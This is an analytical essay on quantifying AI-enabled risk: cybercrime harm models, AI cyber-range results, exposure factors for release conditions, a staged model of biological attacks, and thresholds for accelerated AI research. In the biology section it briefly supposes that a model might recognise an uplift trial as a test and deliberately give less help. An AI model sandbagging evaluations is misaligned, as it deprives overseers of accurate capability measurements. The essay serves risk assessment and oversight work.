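The calculation follows the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). An analyst defines the attack scenarios, builds a risk model of each, and estimates the harm expected without AI. The analyst then chooses indicators of AI capability, estimates how much AI changes each part of the risk model, and adds up the results. Anterola and colleagues apply the method to ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems.

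For each kind of attack, the expected harm per year is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. AI could change any of the three. If the subscript 0 marks values without AI and the subscript 1 marks values with it, AI adds

ΔE[H] = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀).

The total is the sum of this over all ten kinds of attack.

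The published figures come from a simpler version. Anterola and colleagues hold the harm per success at h₀ and assume that AI leads to extra attempts equal to a fraction q of N₀. The extra attempts succeed with probability p. An exposure factor s adjusts for the release condition, and equals 1 for a public interface. The added harm from one kind of attack is then

s × q × N₀ × p × h₀.

For ransomware attacks on large firms, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, a 60% success rate for the extra attempts, and $4 million per success. Public release therefore adds

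1 × 0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion.

These are the figures for a model at the level of Mythos Preview:

| Kind of attack | N₀ | q | P₀ | p | h₀ | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 10% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.20 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 10% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.20 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 17% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.00 billion |
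| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 20% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 50% | 60% | $4 million | $12.00 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 50% | 60% | $4 million | $6.00 billion |
| Four advanced kinds, such as attacks on critical infrastructure | 3,272 in all | 2–5% | 10–20% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

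The simpler version leaves out the help that AI gives to attackers who would have attacked anyway. It assumes that a criminal who already sends phishing emails keeps a 10% success rate, while the extra attempts succeed 12% of the time. If existing attackers also reached the higher rates in the first six rows, the fuller equation would add $96.5 billion, for a total of about $164 billion.

### Where the $500 billion comes from

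Anterola and colleagues chose the values of N₀, P₀ and h₀ in the table so that harm without AI would add up to $500 billion a year; nobody measured them. The total comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). It reviews 27 earlier estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and then builds its own from three parts.

The part for businesses starts with a British government survey of 2,180 firms. Of these, 43% had a breach or attack within a year, and 16% of those suffered real harm. Each harmed firm's worst incident cost £8,260 on average, or $726 when averaged over every firm in the survey. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to include each firm's other incidents, by 1.4 million British firms, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to get from Britain to the world. This gives a little under $180 billion,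 which they round to $200 billion.

They label the 3, the 1.8 and the 32 as subjective assumptions. The 3 is the least certain. The survey suggests that a firm with any breaches had about 20 a year, so the right multiplier could be anything from 1, if only the worst incident cost money, to 20, if they all cost the same. The survey also had cost data from fewer than 80 large firms, so the average could depend heavily on whether they included one giant employer.

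For individuals, they scale up a 2020 American survey of about 10,000 adults and get roughly $200 billion. For defence, they take market researchers' estimates of around $200 billion in security spending and assume that half goes on prevention. The three parts add up to $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

This estimate is more careful than most, and Lukosiute and colleagues are open about its limits. But it does not fit the risk model well, because Anterola and colleagues divide the whole $500 billion among successful attacks, including the $100 billion that firms spent on preventing attacks. Their dollar figures are also proportional to the total, so uncertainty in the total alone means the $67.9 billion could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. They cite the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024 as a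 lower bound on the harm.

A highly capable model open to everybody would still probably add at least $1 billion to cybercrime losses. That is a rise of only 0.2% if losses are now $500 billion, or 1% if they are $100 billion, and a smaller effect would be surprising. This conclusion follows from how much cybercrime there already is, so reaching it doesn't require testing a model.

### What the experts estimated

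Estimating how much AI helps an attacker is harder. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divide an attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts estimate the probability that an attacker gets through each stage after getting through the one before. The paper then uses a Bayesian network, a set of variables whose probabilities depend on each other, to estimate how a change in a model's test scores affects expected yearly losses.

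According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the main indicators were two public tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimated what a given score would mean for each stage. The human experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates, see each other's, and revise their own. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and the simulated experts covered the other eight.

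*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reasonably argues that early estimates have to rely on experts because AI-enabled attacks have so few precedents, and that American nuclear regulators successfully do the same. This argument doesn't apply very well to simulated experts, because a language model's guess at what a security expert would say adds little evidence beyond what the model learned in training.

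Anterola and colleagues borrow the stage probabilities for the ransomware scenario and apply them to a takeover of a large firm's network:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084.

The factors stand for gaining access, running code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network, collecting data, getting it out, and doing damage or extracting money. But the dollar figures use a success rate of 0.60, which comes from a test of Mythos Preview on a practice network. Anterola and colleagues say that the factors and the test give estimates of the same quantity that differ about sevenfold, and that they cannot yet explain the difference.

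Part of the gap arises because the practice attack begins after the attacker has gained access and ends before anybody pays a ransom. Without the first and last stages, the product of the experts' probabilities is about 0.17, which is still between a quarter and a third of 0.60. If the test result is accurate for the stages it covers, the whole attack should succeed with probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 29%. The added harm from the two attacks on large firms would then be about $8.6 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The rest of the gap may exist because the practice network has no defenders.

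### The practice network

The network is The Last Ones, a cyber range that AISI built to simulate a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks (Folkerts et al., 2026, *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*). The model has to complete 32 steps, ending in full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. A standard run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

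The table combines the results that Anterola and colleagues collected with those of UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart. The last column gives the true success rates consistent with each result at 95% confidence. It is a one-sided upper bound where the model never succeeded, and an exact two-sided interval otherwise.

| Model | Released | Average steps | Full completions | Consistent success rates |
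|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov. 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | Up to 18% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb. 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb. 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr. 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr. 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The data cannot establish Anterola and colleagues' claim that the first three models have success rates below 5%. A model that succeeds with probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a model with a 26% success rate would still fail ten times in a row about once in twenty. The evidence is weaker still for two of the models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that only five of the 15 runs for Opus 4.5, and five of the ten for GPT-5.3 Codex, went up to the full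 budget. Five failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 45%.

Showing that the rate was below 5% would take 59 failures in a row. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run with either Opus model at about $85, so all 59 runs would cost only about $5,000.

The same arithmetic undermines the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose. Their rule requires a company to strengthen its safeguards when the lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero. They use the bound to stop the decision from depending on "a single noisy draw", and calculate it with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives an exact interval even for a small number of runs. But a single success in any number of runs puts the exact lower bound above zero and triggers the rule, because a model with no chance of success could never have succeeded.

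That may still be a sensible rule. No model had completed the range before 2026, and it is easier to agree on whether a model has ever done it than on whether its success rate exceeds some chosen figure. But the outcome depends on the number of runs. A model with a 5% success rate would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 95% chance in 59. Anterola and colleagues want the number of runs fixed in advance, which prevents a company from stopping while the results favour it, but a low number would still favour the company. A better rule would require enough failed runs to put the upper bound on the success rate below an agreed figure.

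The runs are also weaker evidence for ranking the models than the headline scores suggest. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good, a split as uneven as two completed runs to six would occur by chance about one time in six. Mythos Preview completed only three of ten runs in AISI's first report. On AISI's shorter expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, with 71.4% to 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

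### Newer models and a harder range

By August, four closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts, so AISI needed a harder test. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation in AISI's tests.

The Last Ones is easy in important ways. It has no active defenders, models aren't penalised for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to finishing The Last Ones, never solved Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2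 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer Astra model solved it in 12 out of 12 runs.

Twelve successes out of 12 support a true success rate of at least 78%. This evidence is much stronger than anything in the table and comes from a more realistic target. It also means AISI's hardest range can no longer distinguish the best models from even better ones.

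This causes a problem for the whole method. Murray and colleagues say that a good indicator should be relevant to risk, validated by independent researchers, and unsaturated, meaning the best models still have room to improve. Cybench was one of the two main indicators in December 2025. By July 2026, the best models scored about 93% on it, and Anterola and colleagues had rejected it. They chose The Last Ones instead, although Mythos Preview had already completed it in six of ten attempts. Each replacement needs new expert estimates to connect its scores with real attacks, and these take time to collect.

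### How little the score changes the total

In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, the result on The Last Ones affects only ransomware and data theft against large firms. If c is the share of runs that a model completes, their figures for public access reduce to

added harm = $49.9 billion + c × $30 billion.

The total is $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview, with c at 0.6, and $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, with c at 0.2. The small number of test runs therefore adds little uncertainty to the total. Even the wide interval for Mythos Preview's c, from 0.26 to 0.88, only changes its total to between about $58 billion and $76 billion.

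But a model that never completes the range still adds $49.9 billion. Most of that comes from phishing, malware and email fraud, for which Anterola and colleagues assumed the extra attempts and success rates without using any test. If the limit is $1 billion, every publicly available model in the calculation exceeds it by a factor of about 50 or more, whatever it scores on the test.

They correctly say that their trigger does not depend on the dollar calculation. The calculation therefore does not identify the capability level at which risk becomes too high, which is what Koessler and colleagues wanted a risk model to do. The trigger marks a striking change in what models can do, and it does not follow from the dollar figure, which covers a large amount of low-skill crime.

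Linking capability tests more closely to risk would require testing how much AI helps with common crimes. Researchers could measure how many more people respond to phishing messages when a model writes them, or how many more targets a fraudster can handle in a day. Studies with human participants would be especially useful because they measure how much a model helps people, not just what it can do. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes such a study using technical hacking puzzles. With chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to work, both novices and people with some technical background found the harder puzzles very difficult. RAND says that people with no expertise can now solve all of them using AI agents. This is a large change in who can do the work, although the puzzles don't include defenders or anything to steal.

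### One score under different release conditions

Release conditions change the total much more than the test does. With the same model and the same score of six in ten, the calculation gives:

| Release condition | Exposure factor s | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
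| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Where the table gives a range, s depends on the attacker. Anterola and colleagues expect vetting to keep out nearly all low-skill criminals but to work less well against governments, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers. In general, they calculate the factor as

s = A × C × T × D + L.

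Here A is attackers' access to the model, C is how much of its capability they can still use, T is how much work they can get through, and D is the chance that the developer fails to detect them. L is leakage, such as stolen weights. Anterola and colleagues assume the values of s in the table and cite no source for them.

The calculation can also run backwards, from a limit on harm to a target for safeguards. To keep the added harm to $1 billion, the developer must reduce exposure to

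$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.0147,

or about 1.5% of what it would be with a public interface. For a limit of $500 million, it would be 0.74%. The first target becomes about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year without AI, and 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion. It hardly depends on the test, since even a model that never completed the range would have to get down to 2%.

A target like this is useful because it applies to all of a developer's safeguards together. Suppose vetting lets through one attacker in ten, and limits on capability, limits on use and better detection each halve the remaining exposure. The result is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, which meets the target. If attackers regain another 1% through stolen accounts, the total rises to 0.0225 and the developer misses the target, so a small leak can matter more than a fairly big improvement in a filter.

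No developer has published figures that could go into this formula. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a jailbreak test, but exposure could be higher or lower than the remaining 8.5%. It could be higher because an attacker can rephrase a refused request, or lower because monitoring might catch attackers who get past the refusals. An auditor would need to know how often vetting accepts impostors, how often attackers evade the monitors, and how many accounts thieves take over.

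The favourable result for vetted customers depends on such figures, including the assumption that vetting removes 99.9% of the exposure to the lowest-skilled attackers. If it removed only 95%, phishing and common malware alone would add $1.3 billion a year, and the model would be over the limit. Anterola and colleagues rightly treat the 1.5% as something to audit, not as proof that vetting works.

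Test results also depend on the token budget. Folkerts and colleagues found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI expects further gains above 100 million. A completion rate measured at one budget may therefore understate what a criminal with a larger budget could do with the same model.

A criminal can also try again. Kimi K3 completed one run in ten. If its attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 65% chance of at least one success. At $85 a run, they would cost $850, compared with the $4 million of harm that Anterola and colleagues assume for a successful attack on a large firm. In practice, the first failed attempt might alert the victim, a possibility the range leaves out. But attackers who don't care which company they hit can move on to the next one, so the same score might mean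 a 10% chance of success in one setting and a much higher chance in another.

Restrictions on one model also become less useful as others catch up. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A full run on the range cost about $46 with one of these open-weight models, GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model got less far. Users can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, and the developer can never withdraw those weights. A closed developer that reduces exposure to 1.5% limits its own contribution, but this keeps the same abilities away from attackers for only a few months.

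### A yearly total and a single disaster

The $1 billion limit comes from California's law on frontier AI, where it refers to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and say they use the figure only for its order of magnitude. This understates the problem, because their own inputs give a completely different answer when the limit is applied to a single incident, as it is in the law.

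Only two of the ten kinds of attack have an average harm above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and strategic compromise of a country's systems, at $10 billion. The expected number of extra successes per year is

(0.02 × 60 × 0.002) + (0.02 × 12 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0026,

or about one in 380 years. A publicly available model that exceeds the limit nearly seventyfold as a yearly total would hardly ever cause an incident of the kind the law describes.

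The two measures are also sensitive to different assumptions. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI-enabled attempts at these two kinds of attack nearly always fail. If they succeeded 10% of the time, as the calculation assumes for existing attackers, the yearly total would rise by about $0.6 billion, or less than 1%, but extra billion-dollar incidents would go from one every 380 years to one every seven. The Zero Energy results make the assumption that attempts nearly always fail look less safe than it did in July.

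The baseline for these attacks is doubtful too. It implies that, without any help from AI, six successful attacks a year cost $3 billion each and more than one costs $10 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues use WannaCry, the worldwide ransomware outbreak, as an example of an exceptionally costly incident, and $10 billion is their high estimate for it. One of those a year seems far too many. On the other hand, the calculation gives every successful attack the average cost for its kind, so it misses the chance that an attack on a software supplier, which costs $500 million on average, will cost several billion.

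Attacks can also spread from one victim to many. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends that a risk model for one system cover whether an attack on it could spread to others. Anterola and colleagues add up the ten kinds of attack as if they were separate, although a stolen password can be the first stage of a ransomware attack. They suggest replacing the sum with an attack tree, which would follow each combination of events to its final outcome.

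A better way to estimate the risk of a single disaster is to model one directly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from GovAI, studies programs that spread by themselves between machines. It finds that the main bottleneck is developing "elite exploits", which work on widely used software without the victim doing anything. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop them, the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. The researchers also asked security experts and forecasters how likely a single worm would be to do at least $10 billion of damage during 2026 if this ability were widely available. This is the kind of probability that a limit on single incidents requires, though the answers came from a small pilot survey.

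### The attacks of autumn 2026

If the calculation is roughly right, the widespread use of capable models should have produced more attacks, especially simple ones. For several months, this increase was hard to see. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 22 September 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Officials gave a similar account in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 3 November 2026).

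Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used automated tools intended for testing defences. The attackers combined these with cheap open models or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new.

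The two November reports can both be true. Officials first said that exploitation had not risen in line with the number of vulnerabilities software makers were finding, whereas the NCSC later counted attacks involving AI. If criminals used AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out without it, AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply while the total barely changed.

Even so, the NCSC's account supports the general shape of the calculation, in which most of the harm comes from more attempts at familiar crimes. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing attackers' goals. The NCSC's account gives less support to the assumed jump in success rates, since the agency saw no new weaknesses. It doesn't support any particular value of q, because "a marked rise" could mean 15%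 or 150%.

The same reports also contain evidence about defence, which the calculation leaves out. Anterola and colleagues suggest that defensive AI is probably most mature against simple attacks, which account for most of their estimated harm. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled three quarters, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Faster patching is some evidence of such an effect. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But Dave Chismon, also of the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expected attacks to grow as a result.

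Incident reports can show that attackers used AI, and sometimes which tools they used, but they usually can't establish whether the attack would have happened without AI, which the calculation requires. They also rarely identify one developer's model as the cause, particularly when an attacker can switch to a similar one. A developer would therefore have almost no data for checking its own risk estimate against the events of the autumn.

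Better surveys would be of limited help. Suppose the added harm was $67.9 billion, a rise of 13.6%, and came entirely from more victims. In the British survey, the number of firms reporting a harmful breach would rise from about 150 to about 170. Random sampling alone gives the difference between two such surveys a standard deviation of about 17, so a rise of 20 could easily be chance. Even a rise too large to be chance might be due to a new criminal gang or a war.

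Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that no data source can directly detect an increase in total damage due to AI. They recommend more specific indicators, such as signs of AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in hiring by fraud operations. These won't measure total damage in dollars, but they could replace some of the guesses. The NCSC's finding about illegal resellers is a start, because resellers are one way around a developer's access controls, and an auditor could try to find out how much access they sell.

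## Measuring risk with little data: biological weapons, automated AI research and loss of control

Criminals attack computers every day, so researchers can compare estimates of cyber risk with actual losses. They have very little such data for the other severe risks that AI companies track. Terrorists hardly ever attempt sophisticated biological attacks, AI has only recently begun to speed up AI research, and nobody has seen a model escape human control with catastrophic results.

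### Six stages of a biological attack

Anterola and colleagues began with the approach they had used for cyber attacks, multiplying the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm from each success, but they declined to give a number for biological weapons. They put the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in modern times at effectively zero. Because nobody has seen a whole attack of this kind succeed, the probability of success and the death toll are both guesses. An expert who overestimates bioterrorism may never see data that contradict the estimate, whereas such data eventually appear for ransomware.

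They did work out what a risk model would need. They divide an attack into six stages and write p₁ to p₆ for the attacker's chance of getting through each one after getting through those before it. The probability of success is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

The missing input is how much AI raises each of these six probabilities. Existing tests cover some stages much better than others:

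| Stage | Main barrier | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Information | Written questions that the best models now find too easy |
| Acquiring materials | Physical access, screening of orders | OpenAI's tests of models with biology tools, whose method is unpublished |
| Enhancing the agent | Tacit knowledge | Virology questions, on which GPT-5.5 scored about 52% and experts about 22%, and a newer design test |
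| Preparing it for use | Tacit knowledge | Part of one OpenAI test of laboratory troubleshooting |
| Delivery | Physical and operational | No specific test |
| Avoiding detection | Institutions | No specific test |

Anterola and colleagues argue that AI's help with planning and enhancement may hardly affect P as long as the physical stages of acquisition, preparation and delivery remain difficult.

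Their formula does not quite support this. Suppose a novice's chances at the six stages are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, which multiply to 5 in a million. If AI raises the first chance from 0.2 to 0.8, P rises to 20 in a million, even though the physical work is no easier. The hard stages keep P low, but help at an early stage still multiplies it. Help with planning is harmless only if attackers could already plan well without it. The later stages still deserve more attention because the chances of success there have more room to rise. In this example, perfect help with planning could multiply P by at most 5, while perfect help with preparation could multiply it by 20.

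Attackers may also have several ways to complete a stage. If each of three independent ways to acquire the materials works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A risk model with only one route would understate the chance of completing that stage by a factor of nearly three. The physical barriers may not last, either. Anterola and colleagues cite systems that automate the design of gene-editing experiments, and others that guide people through laboratory work using smart glasses and robots. None of these systems has been shown to be able to help with a complete attack.

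### What the trials measured

A controlled trial can estimate how much AI helps by giving the same task to people with and without a model. According to Anterola and colleagues, biology's closest equivalent to the expert study of cyber attacks is a 2024 RAND trial led by Christopher Mouton. Red teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The trial found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. This result is evidence about the planning stage and, less directly, about P as a whole, since the judges scored complete plans. It doesn't give a probability for any one stage, and the trial tested models that are now very old.

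Anthropic's trials are more recent and cover more of the chain. Protocols written with the help of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. For Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the ratio was 1.97, just below the warning threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. A model might also have recognised the trial as a test and deliberately given less help.

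A larger trial would reduce the noise, but a protocol's score still wouldn't be its probability of success. A protocol that scores 80 isn't necessarily twice as likely to work as one that scores 40, and if each contains an error that ruins the experiment, neither will work. In their April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's reviewers judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Judging whether a plan is likely to succeed comes closer to providing what a risk model requires.

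Trials of single stages would probably be the most useful. If 5% of novices complete a task without AI, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate. If 30% complete it without AI, about 40 people in each group are enough. Few novices would complete a whole chain of laboratory work, so a trial of all of it would have to be very large. These trials would not measure how many people will attempt an attack or how many would die, and nobody could safely run one on delivering a weapon.

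For those terms, developers must rely on experts. Anterola and colleagues want panels that include specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence to estimate a range for AI's effect on each stage. A computer would then draw a value from each range and multiply the values together, repeating this thousands of times. Stricter safeguards would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the results, AI raised P by more than some factor, such as 2, mostly through the hard physical stages. A consortium led by the research group FAR.AI is working on these methods for the EU. Experts could instead forecast the yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic directly. This is easier to compare with a risk limit, but reviewers have fewer assumptions to dispute.

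The proposed trigger would also miss some attacks that California law already counts as catastrophic. Anterola and colleagues designed it for mass-casualty attacks because the companies' thresholds describe those. The law counts any incident with more than 50 deaths, and an attack that kills 60 people might use a much simpler method.

### A limit on the speed of progress

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of improving AI. It doesn't kill anybody by itself, but it could make every other risk grow faster than defences can adapt, and it could produce models that nobody has had time to understand. Anterola and colleagues decided they could not model the routes to harm because nothing like this has happened before, so they proposed a limit on the speed of AI progress instead.

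The starting point was the companies' own thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. OpenAI's is an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

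The first two both amount to twelve months more progress than usual. A year at double speed produces two years' worth of progress, and three months at five times the usual speed produces fifteen months' worth. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum, under which a model has crossed the threshold if it causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

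But the equivalence covers only the extra progress. A company that kept up a steady doubling for five years would cross Anthropic's threshold in the first year but never cross the common one.

To apply the rule, an auditor chooses a measure of capability and fits a baseline trend r₀ for a fixed period. If a company's latest model scores C₂ at time t₂, and an earlier one scored C₁ at time t₁, the recent rate is

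r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁).

The company has crossed the threshold if r is at least 5 × r₀ and the two models are at least three months apart. Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4.

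The public version of the index shows a similar result for the autumn. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, the group gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. These models came out 67 days apart, so the rate was about 27 points a year, or 1.9 times the trend. If each score were off by a point, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.7. The gap is too short for the rule, and the models come from rival companies, but the ratio is still far below the threshold of 5. To cross it, a company would have to gain 17.5 points in three months.

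The baseline matters at least as much as the scores. The forum writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the slope of the index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. The 14 points a year is therefore the faster rate, and the autumn's progress was nearly four times the earlier rate of about 7 points a year. Anterola and colleagues want a fixed baseline period because a baseline that keeps rising as progress accelerates might hide the acceleration.

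An auditor can test for a break in the trend by fitting one straight line to all the scores, then two lines with different slopes, and checking whether the two lines fit better by enough to justify the extra complexity. Epoch AI looked for a break in four measures and found none in one of them, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not aimed their recent training at such conditions, so the acceleration in the other measures may partly reflect what companies chose to train for.

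Anterola and colleagues describe the rule as conservative because it relies on past progress, and a new model can't have contributed to the progress that produced it. This makes the rule easier for companies to accept, but it also means the rule takes effect only after a company has made at least fifteen months of ordinary progress in three months.

### Anthropic's factor of two

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR found a central estimate of the speedup just below 2 in that version, and calculated that a leading indicator implied 1.97. The gap between these figures and the threshold of 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

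METR's staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't determine which figure is best.

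Anthropic's threshold also depends on the cause of the acceleration. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. One model that Tadepalli uses makes progress proportional to

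labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.46. If the company bought the extra compute only because AI had produced more ideas to test, it is debatable whether that compute should count separately. nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic got its speed-up from reasoning models about a year after OpenAI did.

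In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold measures the speed of progress, which is only a proxy for risk, like a score on a virology test. Nobody has yet worked out how much risk a doubling of that speed adds.

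### OpenAI's text-prediction curve

Benchmarks become less useful as models master them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which doesn't depend on a set of tasks, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

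Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, gives a probability to every possible next one. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its loss is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Developers measure this after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

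Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the geometric mean probability a model gives to the right token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

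OpenAI has passed the common threshold by this measure, since its progress has been more than five times faster than trend for about nine months, but it is still far from the threshold by the ECI. On that index, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 in November, only about 5 points above September's GPT-6 Astra.

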